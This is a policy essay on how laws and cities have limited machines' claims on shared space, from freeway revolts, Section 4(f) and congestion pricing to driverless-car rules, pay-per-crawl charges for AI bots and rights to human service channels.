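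We can't tell from the correlation how many freeways the protests stopped, because nobody kept a systematic record of them. But the timing is consistent with the protests having an effect, and the changes were largest in central areas, where residents had the most to lose. Later freeways also tended to run through neighbourhoods that were less dense, less educated and more Black. Land there may have been cheaper, and residents may have been less able to use the new hearings. The power to refuse freeways probably moved some of them to neighbourhoods where residents couldn't use that power.

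### A rule for parks

The best-known legal limit on highways is Section 4(f) of a 1966 transport law. It bars federal officials from approving a project that takes land from a public park, wildlife refuge or historic site unless no "feasible and prudent" alternative exists and the project does everything possible to limit the harm. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Section 4(F)*, Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas proposed the provision after planners routed a San Antonio freeway through parkland because they considered this less disruptive than taking homes and businesses.

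Highway officials first read "prudent" loosely and kept routing roads through parks. Opponents of a plan to run Interstate 40 through Overton Park in Memphis sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ordered a new review. Justice Thurgood Marshall called the section "a plain and explicit bar" to federal money for such roads, except in the most unusual cases. The park route was dropped, and Interstate 40 now goes around the north of the city. The rule is still in force, and FHWA's *Environmental Review Toolkit* says that officials may reject an alternative that avoids a park only if it causes severe problems that substantially outweigh the importance of protecting the park.

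San Antonio got around the rule in 1973, when the Texas delegation persuaded Congress to declare that the freeway was no longer a federal project. Texas finished it with its own money, and it opened in 1978. The rule also did not protect homes, and a planner who could not build through a park had one fewer alternative to demolishing them.

### Who decides about driverless cars

Cities often have no legal power to refuse driverless cars. In California, the state licenses them. On 14 September 2026, San Diego's council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how the cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Council member Sean Elo-Rivera had asked for the same power before Waymo's service arrived, mainly because many people earn money by driving, according to 10News' *Waymo coming to San Diego in 2026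 gets mixed reactions*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since used the state's own power to bar Waymo from freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, where nobody was hurt, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return. San Diego transport officials responded by renewing their call for local control, and also cited an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

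On 1 October the Minneapolis council approved an ordinance that would require a person in every driverless vehicle (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Supporters wanted to protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it as a back-door ban. Two weeks later the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto, two votes short of the nine it needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*; CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). Supporters plan to try again, and neighbouring St. Paul has asked its planning commission to study possible rules.

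Frey had a point, since paying someone to sit in each car removes much of the reason for making it driverless. The monitor would also do little for people on foot, who may be safer around a car that reliably stops. A city could protect walkers better by refusing particular uses of space, such as pick-up zones at bus stops or fences along the curb. Chicago's expiring robot permit is closer to this, because the council must decide again after seeing how the robots affect the sidewalk.

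In March 2026 driverless cars were legal in about half the United States, while New York and Washington, D.C. still required a human operator, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). City leaders in Boston and Seattle had proposed banning them.

Congress may take some of this power away. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, one of its sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it, but expected an eventual agreement. In May another House committee approved a transport bill that could override some state and local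 rules on driverless trucks, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. These bills would give residents less say, the opposite of what Congress did during the freeway revolts.

### Nine dollars to enter Manhattan

A charge lets machines in but makes their owners pay for the space they take. On 5 January 2025 New York began charging most drivers $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, or $2.25 at night. About 27 million fewer vehicles entered in the first year, a fall of 11 percent, according to the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's subways and buses. Cody Cook and colleagues found from Google Maps data that traffic in the zone moved about 15 percent faster in the first months.

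A charge can reduce congestion where new lanes and extra buses did not, because it also applies to the drivers who would otherwise fill the space it frees. Suppose driving is worth $6 more to a woman than taking the subway, but the delay her car causes costs other people $10 in total. Without a charge she drives, and everyone together is $4 worse off than if she had taken the subway. With a $9 charge she takes the subway. A plumber who values driving his van at $40 more than taking the subway pays the $9 and gets there sooner.

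The charge also raised more than $500 million in its first year. State law gives the money to the MTA, which is using it to back $15 billion of investment in public transport, including signals, trains and station lifts. The Highway Trust Fund, by contrast, used money from drivers to build more highways.

Politics nearly stopped New York's congestion charge. Governor Kathy Hochul paused the plan weeks before it was due to start in 2024 and later cut the charge from $15 to $9. The Trump administration withdrew federal approval in February 2025, but a federal judge kept the charge running. Stockholm's experience suggests that such charges become more popular once they are in place. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth during a trial in 2006. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority then voted to keep it.

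London's results are less encouraging for drivers. Traffic entering the zone fell by 18 percent after charging began in 2003, but within about five years congestion had returned nearly to its old level. This was partly because of roadworks and partly because the city had given road space to buses and pedestrians, so the charge still helped people without cars.

A flat charge takes a larger share of a low wage than of a high one. New York halves its congestion charge for low-income drivers after their first ten trips in a month, and most low-paid workers in the city already commute by public transport. The same charge would be much harder to defend in a city without good trains.

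### Charging bots by the page

Web servers answer each request with a number, such as 404 for a missing page. The code 402, "Payment Required", dates from the 1990s, but hardly anyone used it until AI companies began copying the web on a large scale. In July 2025, Cloudflare opened a trial of pay per crawl, a system that uses the code to charge crawlers. A site's owner sets one price per page and decides whether each company's crawler may enter free, must pay or is blocked. A crawler that has to pay gets a 402 reply stating the price. If its operator accepts, the crawler repeats the request with a line agreeing to the price, and the server sends the page. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

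Crawlers must prove who they are with a digital signature, since otherwise any program could pose as one that is let in free. A crawler whose operator has no payment account is blocked. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that its customers were already sending more than a billion 402 replies a day, which are demands for payment that crawlers have not paid. No public figure seems to exist for how much crawlers have paid through the system.

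Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched a similar method called x402 in May 2025. It lets a program pay immediately in digital dollars without opening an account, which suits an AI agent that visits a site once. Its backers have reported very many transactions, but many of the early ones appear to have been tests and speculation, so the totals are a poor measure of how many sites earn money from agents.

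Large publishers have gained the most, mainly through private contracts. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles. In February 2026 Microsoft opened a marketplace that pays publishers according to how its AI products use their work, and most of the first partners were well-known American media companies. A small site has much less to sell. If one crawler pays a cent per page each month, a site with 10,000 pages earns $100 a month. An AI company can also skip the site and copy the same facts from elsewhere.

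The charge may help human visitors more by discouraging bots than by raising money. At one cent a page, an agent that opened 5,000 pages to choose a camera would run up a $50 bill, so its maker would have good reason to limit how many it opens. A person who opened five pages would still pay nothing. This works only if the site can tell people from bots, and a person mistaken for a bot would get a bill instead of a CAPTCHA. Archives and researchers would also be billed unless site owners exempted them.

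Revenue from New York's charge must go to public transport, but a website owner can spend its fees on anything. Wikimedia comes closer to New York's arrangement. Its paid service gives companies a fast feed of Wikipedia's content, which they would otherwise collect by crawling. In January 2026, Wikimedia named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. The feed takes some load off the servers that people use, and the fees help support a site that anyone can read for free.

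### Buildings without compulsory parking

Repealing a parking minimum costs a city almost nothing. In 2017 Buffalo became the first large American city to abolish its minimums citywide. Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler studied 36 major projects from the next two years and found that 47 percent had fewer spaces than the old code would have required. Mixed-use projects, such as flats above shops, had 53 percent fewer spaces than the old code would have required. Single-use projects had more spaces in total than the old minimum, so O'Toole was right about some developers.

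Seattle reduced or removed its parking minimums near frequent public transport in 2012. C.J. Gabbe, Gregory Pierce and Gordon Clowers examined 868 residential developments from the following five years. Developers built 40 percent less parking than the old rules would have required. That meant about 18,000 fewer spaces and saved about $537 million, or roughly $30,000 a space. At 330 square feet each, those spaces would have covered about 136 acres.

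Neither study compared its city with a similar one that kept its rules, so the results can't show how much parking developers would have built if the rules had stayed. But any building with less parking than the old minimum would have needed a special exemption. The rules in both cities had therefore been forcing some developers to build parking, as Shoup had argued.

Many cities have followed, and California has barred most parking minimums near major public transport stops since 2023. Repealing these minimums lets a developer open a shop for people on foot, but doesn't require anyone to build a sidewalk to it.

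### Services that only work through an app

Few laws require people to use an app, so there is little to repeal. Companies and public offices usually make an app the only way to use their services by closing the alternatives, so the closest counterpart to parking reform is a rule against closing them.

A 2024 European Union regulation requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by about the end of 2026. The wallet is an app for proving one's identity and storing documents such as a driving licence. The regulation makes using it voluntary and forbids public and private services to shut out or disadvantage people who don't. Those people must be able to prove their identity in other existing ways. Because the wallets are so new, authorities have had little chance to enforce these rules.

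General rules on data can sometimes keep a human route open too. In July 2025 a Frankfurt court ruled against Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, for requiring an email address or phone number from anyone who bought its cheapest tickets. The court found that customers had not freely agreed to hand over these details. The railway had already changed the practice.

Elsewhere an app can become almost compulsory. In November 2025 Ryanair stopped accepting home-printed boarding passes. Passengers whose phones fail can get a free paper pass at the airport, but only if they have already checked in online. No country appears to have passed a law that stops shops or airlines from serving only customers who have an AI agent. Passing one now would cause little disruption because hardly any company has wanted to do this yet, whereas parking reformers had to undo 90 years of buildings.

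### A right to a counter, to cash or to a person

Since 1990, the Americans with Disabilities Act has required cities with regular bus routes to also run a booked service, usually by van, for people whose disability prevents them from using the bus. The service must cover the area within three quarters of a mile of a route, at the same hours, for no more than twice the fare. The US Government Accountability Office found that in 2010 a van trip cost an average of $29.30 to provide, compared with $8.15 for a bus trip. The guarantee has kept many disabled people able to travel, but when a city cuts a bus route, it may also stop the van service there.

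In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, applied a similar idea to a decree that required many foreigners to apply for residence permits online. It ruled that the government may make an online procedure compulsory but must help people who struggle with it. For residence permits, the government must also provide another way to apply when someone can't complete the procedure even with help. The government added these provisions in 2023.

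They have not solved the problem. In December 2024 France's Defender of Rights, an official who handles complaints against public services, reported that complaints about the rights of foreigners had risen by about 400 percent since 2020. Many involved the online system. Some people had lost jobs or benefits because their permits ran out while their applications were stuck. Applicants can use the ruling in court, but those whose permits are about to run out need an appointment right away.

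An ordinance that Brussels passed in 2024 is more specific. It requires the region's public bodies to keep a physical counter, a telephone service and a postal address alongside their online procedures, so a breach is easy to recognise.

Two Swiss cantons have put a broader right to digital integrity in their constitutions, which includes a right to an offline life. More than 90 percent of voters backed it in Geneva in June 2023 and in Neuchâtel in November 2024. The wording leaves courts to decide what the right requires. It mainly binds public authorities, so it may not help a customer whose bank closes its counter.

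Laws on cash are much more precise. Massachusetts has required shops to accept it since 1978. New Jersey and Philadelphia followed in 2019 and New York City in 2020. New York City can fine a shop $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. A shop there may refuse cash if it has a machine that turns cash into a prepaid card without a fee. Enforcement depends largely on customer complaints. The laws matter most to households without bank accounts, which made up about 4 percent of American households in 2023. As these laws spread in 2019, Amazon began accepting cash at its cashierless Amazon Go shops, where cameras and sensors normally work out the bill.

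Rules about reaching a person in customer service bear most directly on AI agents and chatbots.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What customers can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and other intermediaries | A means of contact that does not rely only on automated tools | February 2024 |
| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | Firms that sell loans, insurance and similar products online | A person on request, if the firm uses tools such as chatbots to explain the contract | June 2026 |
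| Spanish customer service law | Large companies and providers of basic services | A person on request, with most calls answered within three minutes | Late December 2026, after a year to adapt |

The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but regulators have concentrated on matters such as illegal content and advertising. The Spanish law has smaller fines, up to €100,000 in serious cases. Still, inspectors can measure compliance with its three-minute limit, whereas a company could meet a duty to offer human contact with one employee and a long queue.

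### When the office is open in name only

Britain's tax authority shows how a human route can fail while it stays open. Callers spent the equivalent of 798 years on hold in 2022–23, according to the National Audit Office. In March 2024 the authority announced that it would close its self-assessment helpline for half of each year and send callers online, but it reversed the decision a day later after an outcry. In January 2025 a parliamentary committee accused it of running a deliberately poor phone service to push people online, which it denied. Anyone who gave up on the phone and used the website would have appeared in the figures as someone who preferred it, whatever the authority intended.

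Cost is the main objection to keeping such routes properly staffed. A counter that costs €300 a day to run works out at €2 per visitor if 150 people come and €20 if 15 do. If those 15 people have no other way to claim a pension, €20 may be reasonable. It is harder to justify if most of them could use a phone line that costs a quarter as much.

Agencies can lower the cost of in-person service by sharing counters, since ten agencies with 15 visitors a day each can fill one counter. France has opened about 2,800 offices called France services, where staff help visitors with tax, pensions, health insurance and other matters on behalf of several agencies. The staff know less about each subject than a specialist and can't always make decisions, so some visitors still need to contact the agency.

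Another objection is that few people use the old route, but a small share can still be many people, often those with no alternative. Some people also use a staffed counter only when something goes wrong, so its share of ordinary sales is a poor measure of its value. In 2023 English train companies proposed closing nearly all their ticket offices because the offices sold only about 12 percent of tickets. The public sent around 750,000 responses, and the government asked the companies to drop the plan.

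AI agents could crowd helplines meant for people, a problem cars never caused. They can already phone businesses for their users, and Google offers such a service for checking prices and availability. If many agents called helplines, people would share the queue with machines, and a legal limit on waiting times would become much more expensive to meet. A test to keep agents out would bring back the problems of the CAPTCHA. A separate channel for agents would protect the human line, so people could benefit from a machine route in this case.

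### Cycling in the Netherlands

Road crashes killed more than 3,200 people in the Netherlands in 1971, over 400 of them children. Dutch cities had been widening roads for cars since the 1950s, and cycling had fallen steeply. In the early 1970s, parents and other campaigners formed Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), which blocked streets and lobbied ministers. Then the 1973 oil embargo led the government to ban most driving on several Sundays, and people saw their streets without cars.

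The Dutch national government paid most of the cost of trial cycle routes in The Hague and Tilburg in the mid-1970s. The routes attracted many cyclists, but mostly from nearby streets, so overall cycling hardly grew. One good path is of little use if the rest of the journey is dangerous. In the 1980s Delft improved a whole network, and cycling rose from about 40 to 43 percent of trips, a modest gain, but cycling was already common there.

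Dutch people now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Governments at all levels spend roughly €500 million a year on cycling, or about €30 per resident. Road deaths fell to 675 in 2024. Seat belts, better cars and drink-driving laws account for much of the fall, and deaths also fell in countries that built few cycle paths.

The reversal was easier because it started early, when Dutch cities were still compact and millions of people still owned bicycles. It also didn't require people to give up cars, and the country now has more than three times as many as it had in 1971. Planners kept the routes for cars and rebuilt the human ones beside them, often by taking space from cars on particular streets.

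### Filling in a highway in Rochester

Rochester, New York, built the Inner Loop, a sunken highway around its downtown, in the 1950s and 1960s. The city later lost much of its population, and by the 2010s the highway's eastern section carried only about 7,000 vehicles a day, which an ordinary street can handle. Between 2014 and 2017 the city filled in that section and replaced it with a street with sidewalks and cycle paths. The work cost about $22 million, of which a federal grant paid $17.7 million.

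The project freed about six acres for building. Developers have since built or planned more than 500 homes there, over half of them below market rent, and the city counts $229 million of investment. The city also reports that walking in the area rose by 50 percent and cycling by 60 percent. Few people had walked beside the highway, so a small number of new walkers could produce a large percentage increase. Some of the investment might have gone elsewhere in the city without the project.

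The road could be removed because it had little traffic, was due for expensive repairs and qualified for federal money. San Francisco's voters rejected the demolition of the Embarcadero Freeway in 1986, and the city took it down in 1991 only after an earthquake had damaged it. A city has the best chance to change a route when it must pay for a replacement anyway, which for a highway may happen only once in 50 years.

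Rochester now plans to remove the northern part of the loop, which is longer and cuts several neighbourhoods off from downtown. New York State committed $100 million to it in 2022, more than four times the cost of the eastern part. The new street can reconnect those neighbourhoods, but many of the families whose homes were demolished for the highway moved away more than 60 years ago.
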